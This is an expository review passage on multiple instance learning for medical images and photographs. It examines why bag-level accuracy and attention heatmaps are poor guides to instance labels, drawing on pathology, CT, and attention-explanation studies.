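Pathology is closer to the cases people care about. In *Computer-aided diagnosis from weak supervision*, Kandemir and Hamprecht tested MIL methods on 210 tissue images from 97 patients. Of these images, 143 showed Barrett's cancer, a cancer of the oesophagus. Pathologists had outlined the tumours, so the 14,303 patches had labels too. The table shows four of the ten methods that could score both images and patches, and an ordinary classifier trained on the patch labels.

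| Method | Image AUC | Patch AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SIL-SVM (copied image labels) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| B-KI-SVM | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Axis-parallel rectangles | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| mi-SVM | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Trained on patch labels | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The axis-parallel rectangles method comes from a 1997 paper by Dietterich and colleagues, whose stated goal was to label instances. In this experiment, it did better than mi-SVM on images but no better than chance on patches. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between image and patch AUCs is weak, at about 0.37.

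Copying image labels to patches (first row) and training on real patch labels (last row) gave the same image AUC of 0.92, but the patch AUC was 0.80 with copied labels and 0.91 with real ones. Image AUC therefore doesn't reflect the improvement that came from using the pathologists' outlines. Copying labels also left the scores badly calibrated. SIL-SVM ranked images very well, but its accuracy on them was 68.1%, exactly the share of images that show cancer, so it evidently called every image cancerous.

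B-KI-SVM is a reason for caution about methods advertised for finding instances. It is designed to find a single key instance in each positive bag and assumes that there is exactly one. Kandemir and Hamprecht report that 58% of the patches in their data are cancerous, so the assumption is far off. This high share also favours methods that copy each bag's label to its instances, such as SIL-SVM, because most of the copied labels in a cancer image are right. SIL-SVM might do much worse on slides where tumour covers 1% of the tissue.

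### Retraining on slightly different data

Hospitals without patch outlines can still check whether a model highlights the same regions after retraining. In *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning*, Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues (2017) trained each classifier ten times, each time on a random 80% of the training bags, and compared the labels it gave to instances in the same test set. Any two of these training sets share about 80% of their bags, so one would hope for similar labels.

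Take two trained classifiers, and let $n_{11}$ be the number of instances that both label positive, $n_{00}$ the number that both label negative, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers that only the first or only the second labels positive. The simplest measure is the share of instances on which they agree. But if most instances are negative, this can be high even when the classifiers disagree about every abnormality. Cheplygina and colleagues therefore prefer to leave out the agreed negatives:

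$$S_+ = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01}}.$$

Suppose two classifiers each mark 10 of the 50 regions in a lung scan, and 4 of the regions are the same. Then $n_{11} = 4$, $n_{10} = n_{01} = 6$ and $n_{00} = 34$. The classifiers agree on 38 of the 50 regions, or 76%, but they agree on only a quarter of the 16 regions that at least one of them marked ($S_+ = 4/16 = 0.25$).

The real lung scans came from people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and healthy people, with 50 regions per scan. Cheplygina and colleagues show one patient's scan that all ten versions of a popular classifier, MILES, correctly labelled as diseased. Bag accuracy would count all ten as successes, but the versions disagreed about where the disease was. Of four example regions with emphysema, a form of lung damage, only one was often labelled positive.

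In a comparison of several classifiers on five datasets, the one with the highest bag AUC was often not the most stable. MILES could be accurate but unstable, while mi-SVM and its variants offered a better compromise. One proposed reason is that MILES learns to classify bags first and derives instance labels afterwards, while mi-SVM learns an instance classifier directly. But MILBoost also scores instances directly and was both inaccurate and unstable, so this approach doesn't guarantee accuracy or stability.

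Agreement doesn't prove correctness, though. Every version gave the same emphysema region in the example scan a negative label, and a classifier that labels every instance positive gets $S_+ = 1$ but a bag AUC of 0.5.

### Location labels hidden in the tuning

Even when researchers have instance labels, they can use them in a way that makes learning from bag labels look better than it is. This happened in work on finding objects in photographs, where each training photograph is labelled only with what it contains, such as a duck, and the model has to find the duck. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) treats this task as MIL, with the photograph as the bag and its patches as the instances.

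Class activation mapping (CAM), an early method, uses an image classifier to score each location in an image. It tends to give the highest scores to the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face, so later methods were designed to spread the scores over the rest of the object, often by hiding the distinctive part during training. Published accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a standard set of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes.

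Choe and colleagues argue that much of this progress was an illusion. The new methods had extra settings, such as how much of the image to hide, which some researchers chose by checking results on the test set and others by looking at a few example maps. Both practices gave information about object locations to models that had supposedly learned from image labels alone. The threshold that turns scores into a box caused a similar problem, because a method that spreads its scores more widely can draw better boxes at one fixed threshold without producing a better map.

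They gave every method the same small set of images with known object locations for choosing settings, with about 5 to 25 images per class depending on the collection, and tried 30 random settings for each. They then tested on three collections, measuring the share of correctly placed boxes on two and pixel-level precision on the third. The average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
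| Fixed bell curve centred on the image | 52.3 |
| CAM | 63.8 |
| Best of five later methods | 64.0 |
| Ordinary model trained directly on the location labels | 75.7 |

Several years of new methods had improved on CAM by 0.2 points. The last row shows a simple model trained on the same location labels that the other methods used for tuning. On the bird photographs, this model averaged 92.0 across three kinds of network, while the best MIL method averaged 70.8. Anyone who has a few instance labels may therefore do better to train on them than to use them to choose between bag-trained models. The result was less clear-cut on ImageNet, where the simple model needed 8 to 10 labelled images per class to overtake CAM.

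Without location labels to guide tuning, results could be very poor. On the bird photographs, randomly chosen settings did worse than the fixed bell curve in 66% of cases. Choe and colleagues suspect this is because every photograph shows a bird, so a model attends to the parts that differ between species and never has to learn where a bird ends. They expect that adding photographs without birds would help.

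They also prove that tuning has limits. If some background patches predict the image label better than some parts of the object do, no threshold on those predictions can separate object from background. For example, water may be better evidence of a duck than the duck's feet are. Doran and Ray's condition on $c(x)$ rules out this kind of failure.

Choe and colleagues' protocol still relies on location labels. It scores box accuracy at the threshold that works best on the test images, and their original results also used the training checkpoint that localized best. They later decided that choosing the checkpoint this way was a mistake, because localization fluctuates early in training and its peak is partly noise. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) found that choosing models by image labels alone led to poor localization on birds and ImageNet.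 Choosing them with rough boxes that software generated from the image labels worked about as well as using real boxes. This is encouraging for photographs, where software can often guess an object's outline, but it isn't obvious that similar guesses would be available for a tumour or a step in an episode.

### Brain and chest scans in 2026

The learners in the 2014 comparisons predate the neural networks that researchers now use for MIL, so their exact scores are mostly of historical interest. Newer models show the same gap. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues, 2026) included 21,744 head CT scans, each a bag of 20 to 60 slices, in which radiologists had labelled every slice for bleeding. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) added chest scans labelled for blood clots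 in the lungs and abdominal scans labelled for injuries, for a total of more than 4 million slices. It used slice labels only for testing and for estimating the best achievable scores, not for training, early stopping or choosing settings.

| Method | Head: scan AUC | Head: slice AUC | Chest: scan AUC | Chest: slice AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.888 | 0.286 | 0.656 | 0.461 |
| Mean pooling | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.669 | 0.500 |
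| Learned attention weights | 0.919 | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.558 |
| Attention with Normal Guidance | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.678 | 0.866 |
| Centred bell curve | none | 0.850 | none | 0.780 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.927 | 0.896 | 0.700 | 0.871 |

Mean pooling weights every slice equally, so its slice AUC is 0.5 by construction, yet it classifies whole head scans almost as well as any other method. Max pooling here keeps the highest value of each feature across all slices. It reaches 0.888 on whole head scans, but its slice AUC is only 0.286, meaning it ranks the slice with bleeding below the slice without in about 71% of pairs from the same scan. The slice AUC needs some caution because this kind of max pooling has no natural slice score, and the earlier benchmark left that entry blank.

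The centred bell curve gives the middle slices the highest scores, whatever the scan shows. It beat every existing MIL method that Harvey and colleagues tested on head and chest scans, because bleeding and clots tend to appear near the middle. A slice AUC of 0.8 can therefore come from anatomy alone, so chance is too low a baseline. The bell curve does rely partly on slice labels, because Harvey and colleagues chose it after a brief look at where the positive slices in the head scans tend to be.

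Both studies compute slice AUC only within positive scans and then average it over those scans. This is a fair test of whether a model can find bleeding in a scan known to have it, but it doesn't measure how the model scores slices from scans without bleeding.

Normal Guidance adds a training penalty that pushes the attention weights towards a smooth bell shape, whose centre and width can differ between scans. On chest scans, it raised the slice AUC from 0.558 to 0.866, close to the ceiling estimated using slice labels. The scan AUC rose only from 0.664 to 0.678, less than the roughly 0.02 variation between random data splits, so someone with only scan labels would have little reason to prefer the model trained with the penalty.

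## How attention weights are computed and why they are not instance labels

In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) proposed merging the instances' feature vectors using learned weights, to combine the bag accuracy of embedding pooling with the interpretability of instance pooling. They hoped the weights would identify the key instances. The results were disappointing on head and chest scans, where learned attention weights ranked slices worse than a bell curve that ignored the image.

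### From feature vectors to a bag prediction

First, a neural network turns each instance $x_k$ into a feature vector $h_k$. For images of handwritten digits, Ilse and colleagues used vectors of 500 numbers. A second, much smaller network then gives each instance a raw score:

$$u_k = w^\top \tanh(V h_k).$$

The matrix $V$ converts the feature vector into a shorter list (128 numbers for the digits), the function tanh squeezes each of these into the range from −1 to 1, and the vector $w$ combines them into one number. Next, a softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1, and the model uses them to merge the feature vectors:

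$$a_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_k a_k h_k.$$

Finally, a bag classifier converts the merged vector $z$ into the probability that the bag is positive:

$$P = \sigma(\beta^\top z + b).$$

Here $\beta$ is a vector of learned coefficients, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A "gated" version of the model multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term. Ilse and colleagues added this term because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, which they worried would limit what the weights could express.

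Training adjusts all these parts together so that $P$ matches the bag labels. It never compares $a_k$ with an instance label.

### The original claim and the evidence for it

Ilse and colleagues write that, in a positive bag, instances that are likely to be positive should ideally get high weights. They call the attention network a "proxy" for an instance classifier and conclude that the weights can produce a reliable heatmap.

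Their evidence for this is a set of example images. In one, a bag of 13 handwritten digits is positive because it contains a 9, and the model gives high weights to all the nines. In others, the bags are images of colon tissue and the positive patches show epithelial cells, the type of cell in which colon cancer starts. The attention heatmaps largely match the true positions of these cells, while a max-pooling model picks out only a few of them.

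These examples are encouraging, but all the numerical results in the paper measure bag classification. Both datasets have instance labels, so Ilse and colleagues could have computed an instance AUC. The colon images are also a fairly easy test. *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) reports that 53.5% of the patches in positive colon images are positive, so random selection would be right about half the time. In the breast images that Ilse and colleagues also used, the share is 8.5%.

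Attention heatmaps became common anyway. Eight years later, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) reported that the validity of MIL heatmaps had still barely been investigated.

### Weights only compare instances within a bag

Adding the same number to every raw score in a bag leaves the weights unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. The weights therefore show which instances score higher than others in the same bag, but not whether any of the scores is high. In an entirely healthy slide, the weights still add up to 1, and some patch still has the largest weight. In the attention heatmaps of lymph node slides in *DTFD-MIL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2022), healthy slides always had regions that looked strongly positive. Rescaling the weights within each slide guaranteed at least one such patch.

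Weights also depend on the size of the bag. Suppose one tumour patch has a raw score 5 points above that of every healthy patch. Its weight in a bag of $n$ patches is

$$a = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}.$$

The patch's attention weight is 0.94 in a bag of ten and 0.015 in a bag of 10,000, although the patch and its raw score are the same. Positive instances also lower each other's weights. If a slide has 1,000 tumour patches with equal raw scores, none of them can have a weight above 0.001, so a patch from a large tumour may have a much lower weight than a patch from a tiny one.

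The raw score $u_k$ doesn't have these problems, since it depends only on the patch itself. But it has no natural threshold for calling a patch positive, and it shares the other weaknesses of attention.

### A correct label from flat weights

The feature vectors can carry all the information that the classifier needs, leaving nothing for the weights to do. Suppose each feature vector is a single number, 10 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one. A bag has one positive and nine negatives, and the model gives all ten the same weight, 0.1. Then

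$$z = 0.1 \times 10 + 9 \times (0.1 \times 0) = 1.$$

A negative bag has $z = 0$, so a classifier that labels a bag positive when $z$ exceeds 0.5 gets every bag of this kind right. The attention weights do not distinguish positive instances from negative ones, so their instance AUC is 0.5.

Ilse and colleagues' results suggest that training often gains little from learning informative weights. They compared learned weights with mean pooling, which is the same model with all weights equal. With 50 training bags of about ten digits each, learned weights had a bag AUC of 0.768 and equal weights 0.695. With 500 training bags, the figures were 0.986 and 0.984. On breast tissue, equal weights did slightly better than the basic attention model (0.796 against 0.775) and about as well as the gated one (0.799). Learned weights had a clearer lead on colon tissue, at 0.968 against 0.940. A high bag AUC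 is therefore poor evidence that learned weights are informative, though these results don't prove that the weights were flat.

### Weight, contribution and removal effect

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Because the bag classifier is linear up to the final $\sigma$, one can split its score exactly into one term per instance:

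$$\beta^\top z = \sum_k a_k s_k, \qquad s_k = \beta^\top h_k.$$

Let $s_k$ be the class evidence of instance $k$, and $a_k s_k$ its contribution to the bag score. Suppose a bag has two instances, A and B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and class evidence of −1 and +3. Their contributions are −0.6 and +1.2, which add up to +0.6. If $b = 0$, the model classifies the bag as positive, but a heatmap of the weights would highlight A, which is evidence against that label.

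*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues) explains how this could happen in pathology. Some normal tissue looks very much like cancer, and a model may need to attend to it to count it as evidence against cancer. On the heatmap, that tissue would look the same as a tumour. The paper also notes that a weight doesn't show which class a patch supports. If a model sorts slides into benign, suspicious and malignant, a highly weighted patch could be evidence for any of the three.

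A third quantity is the removal effect, meaning how much the bag score falls when someone deletes an instance and the model rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Writing $\bar{s} = \sum_k a_k s_k$ for the bag score, a little algebra gives

$$\text{removal effect of } k = \frac{a_k (s_k - \bar{s})}{1 - a_k}.$$

The table gives all three quantities for the two examples above, and for a bag that contains two identical positives.

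| Bag | Instance | Weight | Class evidence | Contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten instances, equal weights | The positive | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | Each negative | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two instances, opposing evidence | A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| | B | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Two identical positives | Each | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the first bag, the contributions identify the positive instance even though the weights are flat. In the second, both the contributions and the removal effects have the right signs. But in the last bag, deleting either positive instance doesn't change the bag score, because the other one takes over its weight. *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification*, a 2021 paper on finding tooth decay in X-rays, treats this as correct behavior. Its model can need only one decayed patch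 to make a positive prediction, so removing one of two shouldn't matter. The standard MIL assumption implies the same. Removal effects therefore show what a prediction depends on, but they are a poor way to find every positive instance. A weak positive can even have a negative removal effect. For example, if its class evidence is 2 and the bag score is 3, deleting it raises the score.

Contributions look like the best of the three for finding positives. Zhang and colleagues derived them differently, by adapting Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image an ordinary classifier responds to. For a linear bag classifier, their formula reduces to $a_k s_k$, computed separately for each class. They then converted the results into a probability for each patch. But contributions, like weights, shrink as bags grow, so on a large slide many of these probabilities will be close to 0.5. Zhang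 and colleagues left such patches out of their heatmaps because they carry little information.

The class evidence $s_k$, used without the weights, is also an unreliable instance score. Apart from the constant $b$, it is the score the model would give to a bag containing only instance $k$, but training barely constrains it for instances with tiny weights. A background patch with class evidence of 50 and a weight of 0.0001 adds only 0.005 to the bag score, so the model can classify the slide correctly while a map of $s_k$ shows that patch in deep red.

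The exact split also depends on the bag classifier being linear. Javed and colleagues point out that with further nonlinear layers, two tumour patches with moderate weights may together be strong evidence for cancer, which no score for either patch alone can capture. Some later designs avoid this problem by computing the bag score from instance contributions.

### Why training favours the easiest positives

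*Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (Qu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes attention-based models as lazy because they tend to identify only the easiest positives, such as patches with a lot of tumour. Shin and colleagues similarly found that attention concentrates on a few distinctive positives and treats the rest as negatives.

The mathematics of training makes this unsurprising. Training increases the log-likelihood $\ell$ of the bag label $Y$, and for the linear bag classifier above, the effect of raising one raw score is

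$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_k} = (Y - P)\, a_k\, (s_k - \bar{s}).$$

In a positive bag, $Y - P$ is positive, so training raises an instance's raw score if its class evidence is above the bag's weighted average and lowers it if the evidence is below. Suppose a bag has an easy tumour patch with class evidence of 8, a hard one with 2, and eight healthy patches with 0. With equal weights the average is 1, so at first both tumour patches' raw scores rise. But by the time the easy patch has a quarter of the weight, the average is above 2, and from then on training on this bag lowers the hard patch's score along with those of the healthy patches.

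The other two factors make it difficult for the hard patch to recover. As the prediction approaches the correct label, $Y - P$ approaches zero and the model learns little more from the bag. When $a_k$ is tiny, the patch's update is tiny too, whatever the patch contains. Ilse and colleagues note a related effect on the feature network, which learns more from instances with high weights. They present this as an advantage when training data are scarce, and it may well be one for classifying bags, but it also means that the network learns little from positive instances with low weights.

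In practice all patches share one attention network, so training on other bags can still raise a hard patch's weight. This is much more likely when similar patches are the only positives on some training slides.

For negative bags, $Y - P$ is negative, so training instead moves attention weight towards the instances with the strongest evidence against the positive class. A patch on a healthy slide may therefore get the highest weight because it looks especially healthy.

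### When instances mix before pooling

In Ilse and colleagues' network, $h_k$ depends only on instance $k$. Many newer models first pass the feature vectors through transformer layers, which update each vector using information from the others. This helps when the label depends on how patches relate to each other, but it means that $a_k$ applies to a vector that may contain much information from patches other than $k$.

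If a tumour patch has a feature value of 10 and a healthy patch has 0, a mixing layer that replaces each value with the average of the two leaves 5 at both positions. The model then gets a merged value of 5 whether it puts all its weight on the healthy patch or all of it on the tumour patch. Even the contributions don't identify the source, because they are assigned to positions rather than to the patches that the information came from.

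One can still measure the effect of removing a patch by deleting it before the mixing layers and rerunning the whole model. This takes one run per patch, or 10,000 runs for a large slide, and still misses redundant positive patches. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and Eberle (2024) observe in *xMIL* that existing methods for explaining MIL models either ignore interactions between instances or work only for small bags.

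### The dispute over attention in language models

Language researchers had a similar debate about words instead of patches. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models that weight the words in a text to predict a label. They compared each word's weight with two measures of its importance, one based on gradients (how sensitive the prediction is to the word) and one based on deleting the word. They then changed the weights in trained models to see whether the predictions changed.

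The weights agreed only modestly with the other measures, and very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that emphasized "was" instead and gave the same prediction of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that prediction by only 0.006.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that this test gave the experimenters too much freedom, because it searched for alternative weights separately on each text instead of training a model to produce them. It also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't make it wrong. To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed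 less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On hospital notes labelled for diabetes, one such model matched the original's F1 score of 0.775. But weights of this kind were much less useful when supplied as fixed weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. The simpler model's F1 was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to differ, and 0.404 with equal weights.

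So trained attention does carry some information about which words matter. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached a similar middle position, that attention is a noisy guide to importance and not a fail-safe one. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance to see how soon the decision flipped, and found that multiplying each weight by its gradient gave a better order than the weights alone. In Ilse and colleagues' network, that product equals the contribution $a_k s_k$.

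Jain and Wallace's most negative results apply better to models that mix instances than to the original attention network. Their main models used recurrent layers, which let every word influence the vectors of the others. They also tested a simple encoder that processes each word separately, as Ilse and colleagues' network does with patches. Attention weights correlated less with gradients in the recurrent models, and Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing was the cause. The rank correlation on film reviews was about 0.37 with recurrent layers and 0.65 with the simple encoder, and on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball it was about 0.1 and 0.65.

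The diabetes notes were an exception. They average 1,858 words, of which a few clearly indicate the disease, much like a positive bag with a few key instances. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably when the model predicted diabetes, but when it predicted no diabetes, very different weights usually worked equally well. This is some reason to trust attention more in positive bags with a few clear positives than in negative bags, though the evidence comes from text.

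Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test also applies directly to MIL. They retrained each model with all attention weights equal, and F1 fell by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts. They concluded that such datasets can't settle the dispute, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The MIL version compares an attention model with one that uses mean pooling, and it requires no instance labels. If mean pooling does just as well, the bag results give no reason to believe the heatmap.

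Their defence that attention need only offer one of several explanations is much less helpful for instance scores. If a slide has two tumours, a heatmap that highlights one of them may be a good explanation of why the model called the slide positive, but it is a poor guide for a surgeon who has to remove both. The debate was also mostly about whether attention reveals what a model used, and a model may have used ink on the slide rather than tumour.

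## What tests of attention maps against known instances have found

Some MIL datasets have agreed instance labels, which the debate over attention to words lacked. Pathologists have outlined the tumours in a few public slide collections, so researchers can treat each patch's attention weight as an instance score and compute the AUC against those outlines. A high AUC shows that the model tends to give tumour patches higher weights than other patches, but it doesn't show that the model relied on them, since a patch can have a high weight and little effect on the prediction.

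The other common test removes instances from a bag in order of attention, highest first, and records how the prediction changes. A sharp fall in confidence shows that the model depended on the removed instances. If confidence barely changes, either the map highlighted instances the model did not use or the remaining instances contain similar evidence.

Removal tests require no instance labels, so they can't show whether the model used the right evidence. A heatmap that highlights surgeons' ink, for example, will pass if the model relies on the ink. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, warn more generally that a map of a medical image can be faithful to the model and still be clinically uninformative.

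The result also depends on how the experimenter removes regions or instances. Poolpol and colleagues compared several ways of highlighting regions in breast MRI scans by deleting the highlighted regions and measuring the area under the model's confidence curve, where a lower area means confidence fell faster. When they painted the deleted regions black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, so the test barely separated a good map from a random one. When they instead excluded the regions from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. Black squares probably disrupt the model wherever they are. MIL mostly avoids this problem because the experimenter can leave an instance out of the bag, although a slide reduced to a handful of patches is still unlike anything the model saw in training.

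### The same models on two slide collections

*SGPMIL* (Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2025) compared attention scores from eight models with pathologists' annotations on CAMELYON16 and BRACS. CAMELYON16 contains lymph node slides, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread there. BRACS contains breast tissue slides labelled benign, atypical or malignant. All the models used the same frozen network to turn patches into feature vectors. They included Ilse and colleagues' attention network (ABMIL), Lu and colleagues' model (CLAM), and TransMIL, which mixes the patches with transformer layers before pooling.

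| Model | Patch AUC, CAMELYON16 | Patch AUC, BRACS |
|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.910 | 0.560 |
| CLAM | 0.792 | 0.590 |
| TransMIL | 0.803 | 0.852 |
| DGRMIL | 0.820 | 0.720 |
| BayesMIL | 0.855 | 0.684 |
| MixMIL | 0.670 | 0.528 |
| AGP | 0.950 | 0.832 |
| SGPMIL | 0.979 | 0.899 |

ABMIL's attention locates tumour well on CAMELYON16 but is nearly useless on BRACS. BRACS is only sparsely annotated, so some of ABMIL's apparent errors there may be real lesions that nobody marked. But SGPMIL reached 0.899 against the same annotations, so missing annotations can't explain most of ABMIL's shortfall. TransMIL shows the opposite pattern and easily beats ABMIL on BRACS. A good result on one collection is therefore weak evidence that the same model will highlight the right tissue on another.

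SGPMIL learns a probability distribution over attention scores and averages samples from it. It also replaces the softmax with a function that scores each patch separately between 0 and 1, so that many patches can score highly at once. In one comparison on CAMELYON16, this replacement raised the patch AUC from 0.821 to 0.970, while the slide AUC barely changed, from 0.976 to 0.979. A version that kept the softmax but treated the uncertainties of different patches as independent reached a patch AUC of 0.965, so the softmax alone does not fully explain the lower score.

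### What a patch AUC of 0.8 looks like

TransMIL had a patch AUC of 0.803 on CAMELYON16. On a slide with 100 tumour patches and 9,900 healthy ones, an AUC of 0.8 means that 1,980 healthy patches rank above the average tumour patch. A pathologist working down the ranking could therefore look at a lot of healthy tissue before reaching the tumour.

A stricter measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It averages the share of flagged patches that are truly positive as the threshold drops to include more positives. Random scores get an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positives. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) found in *CAR-MIL* that TransMIL had a slide AUC of 0.999 on CAMELYON16 but a patch AUPRC of 0.282. ABMIL had a slightly lower slide AUC, 0.987, but a patch AUPRC of 0.932.

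That 0.932 is some of the best evidence for attention maps. CLAM reached 0.944, and ACMIL, another attention model, reached 0.954. None of these models was trained on tumour outlines, yet their highest-weighted patches were nearly all tumour.

An attention map can rank instances well and still outline the tumour poorly. Li and Su measured the overlap between highlighted and annotated areas on CAMELYON16 with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. ABMIL scored 0.421. A map that covers 27% of the tumour and no healthy tissue would score about the same, so a strict cut-off for highlighting could explain much of the difference from the AUPRC. The two studies also trained their models separately, which could contribute to the difference.

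TransMIL's Dice score was 0.103, which a map with no false alarms would get by covering about 5% of the tumour area. But TransMIL scored higher than ABMIL, 0.487 to 0.398, on a measure of how many separate tumours a map detects at a given number of false alarms. Its map appears to mark tumours with small spots, which might be good enough for directing a pathologist to a tumour, but not for estimating its size.

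### Ten models and three kinds of scan

In *Sm* (2024), Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues tested ten models on CAMELYON16, prostate biopsies and head CT scans, and reported results for both bags and instances. The table shows some of the CAMELYON16 results.

| Model | Slide AUC | Patch AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CAMIL | 0.984 | 0.742 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.983 | 0.884 |
| SmAP | 0.976 | 0.960 |
| TransMIL | 0.973 | 0.781 |
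| CLAM | 0.960 | 0.849 |
| ABMIL | 0.956 | 0.819 |
| DSMIL | 0.947 | 0.760 |

The best slide classifier, CAMIL, has the lowest patch AUC in the table. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between slide and patch AUC is about 0.52, but most of that comes from two models that did badly on both. Among the eight models with a slide AUC above 0.94, the correlation is about 0.07. On this dataset, slide AUC could be used to spot a model that had failed to learn the task, but it was almost no help in choosing a heatmap from the models that had learned it.

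Castro-Macías and colleagues also plotted the distribution of each model's attention values for tumour and healthy patches, and the models failed in different ways. TransMIL gave low values to both. CAMIL gave high values to tumour patches but medium to high values to healthy ones. CLAM and DSMIL correctly gave healthy patches low values, but their values for tumour patches were spread over the whole range.

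Performance also varied much more between training runs on patches than on slides. Over five runs, ABMIL's standard deviation was 0.011 for slide AUC and 0.074 for patch AUC. Chraki and colleagues found a similar pattern for DSMIL on the same slides, with standard deviations of 0.011 for slide AUC and 0.112 for patch AUPRC. A team that trains one model and checks only its slide AUC could easily get one of the worse attention maps without noticing.

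The repair that Castro-Macías and colleagues propose relies on the fact that a tumour patch usually has tumour patches next to it. Their operator replaces a set of values $U$ with the values $G$ that minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{E}(G) + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert U - G\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{E}(G)$ adds up the squared differences between neighbours and $\alpha$ sets the amount of smoothing. If two neighbouring patches have values of 1 and 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the smoothed values are 2/3 and 1/3.

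Adding this operator to ABMIL gives SmAP. On CAMELYON16, it raised the patch AUC from 0.819 to 0.960 and the slide AUC from 0.956 to 0.976. The gain on prostate biopsies was smaller (0.768 to 0.799), and on head scans the patch AUC fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.798. The improvement came from smoothing the feature vectors before the model computed its attention. Smoothing the attention values themselves left the CAMELYON16 patch AUC at 0.819. With less smoothing, the model found tumour patches better but classified slides worse, so tuning $\alpha$ on slide labels would tend to produce a worse map.

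### Do the top-ranked patches carry the prediction?

The table compares Li and Su's results for attention with those for other ways of choosing the same number of patches. It shows the average change in the models' scores, which measure classification quality or, for some datasets, how well the models order patients by survival.

| Patches chosen by | Change when keeping only these | Change when removing these |
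|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradients | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Selecting patches by attention works much better than selecting them at random. Keeping only the highest-weighted patches reduces performance less than half as much as keeping only random ones. But the discarded patches still matter, and selecting patches by gradient works slightly better with little extra computation.

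The small effect of removal is partly due to redundancy, since most BRACS slides contain more than one group of patches that can preserve the model's decision. Li and Su found an average of 2.2 non-overlapping groups of eight patches per slide, counting a group only if the probability of the predicted class fell by no more than 0.05. Choosing patches in order of attention produced 2.1 groups, and choosing them at random produced 0.07. Attention is therefore good at finding patches that are enough for the prediction, but when a slide has several such groups, it can't identify one of them as the only evidence.

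The choice among those sets also varied from run to run. Li and Su compared the patches selected under different random seeds, using the same overlap measure that Cheplygina and colleagues used for lung scans. The overlap for attention was 0.329, so two runs that each select 100 patches would share about 50.

Li and Su's repair, GCE-MIL, adds a selector to an existing model and trains the two together. The selector starts from eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation" and "mitotic activity". A pretrained model that links pathology images to text supplies a numerical version of each description, from which GCE-MIL computes how well every patch matches it. If $r_{im}$ is the match between patch $i$ and description $m$, and $\pi_i$ is how strongly the selector includes the patch, the coverage of that description is

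$$v_m = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \pi_i r_{im}).$$

One fully included patch with a match of 0.6 gives a coverage of 0.6, a second raises it to 0.84, and a third to 0.94. Each further patch of the same kind adds less, which pushes the selector towards other kinds of tissue. Training also penalises the selector for including more than about 5% of the slide. At test time, the method keeps every patch with $\pi_i$ above 0.5 and adds more until each description reaches a coverage of 0.95.

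With about 5% of the patches on BRACS, GCE-MIL reached a macro-F1 of 0.748, close to the 0.745 for the whole slide. Attention reached 0.597 and random patches 0.431. The overlap between runs rose from 0.329 to 0.606. On CAMELYON16, ABMIL's Dice score rose from 0.421 to 0.547 and TransMIL's from 0.103 to 0.398. The evidence again improved much more than the predictions, as average macro-F1 on whole slides rose by only 0.024.

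The comparison with attention is somewhat uneven, because GCE-MIL trained its models to work from a small selection of patches, while the attention models were trained on whole slides. The GCE-MIL wrapper also changes which patches the model depends on, because training discourages it from using those outside the selection. This is partly why removing the selected patches hurts performance so much, and it means the selection doesn't show which patches the original model was using.

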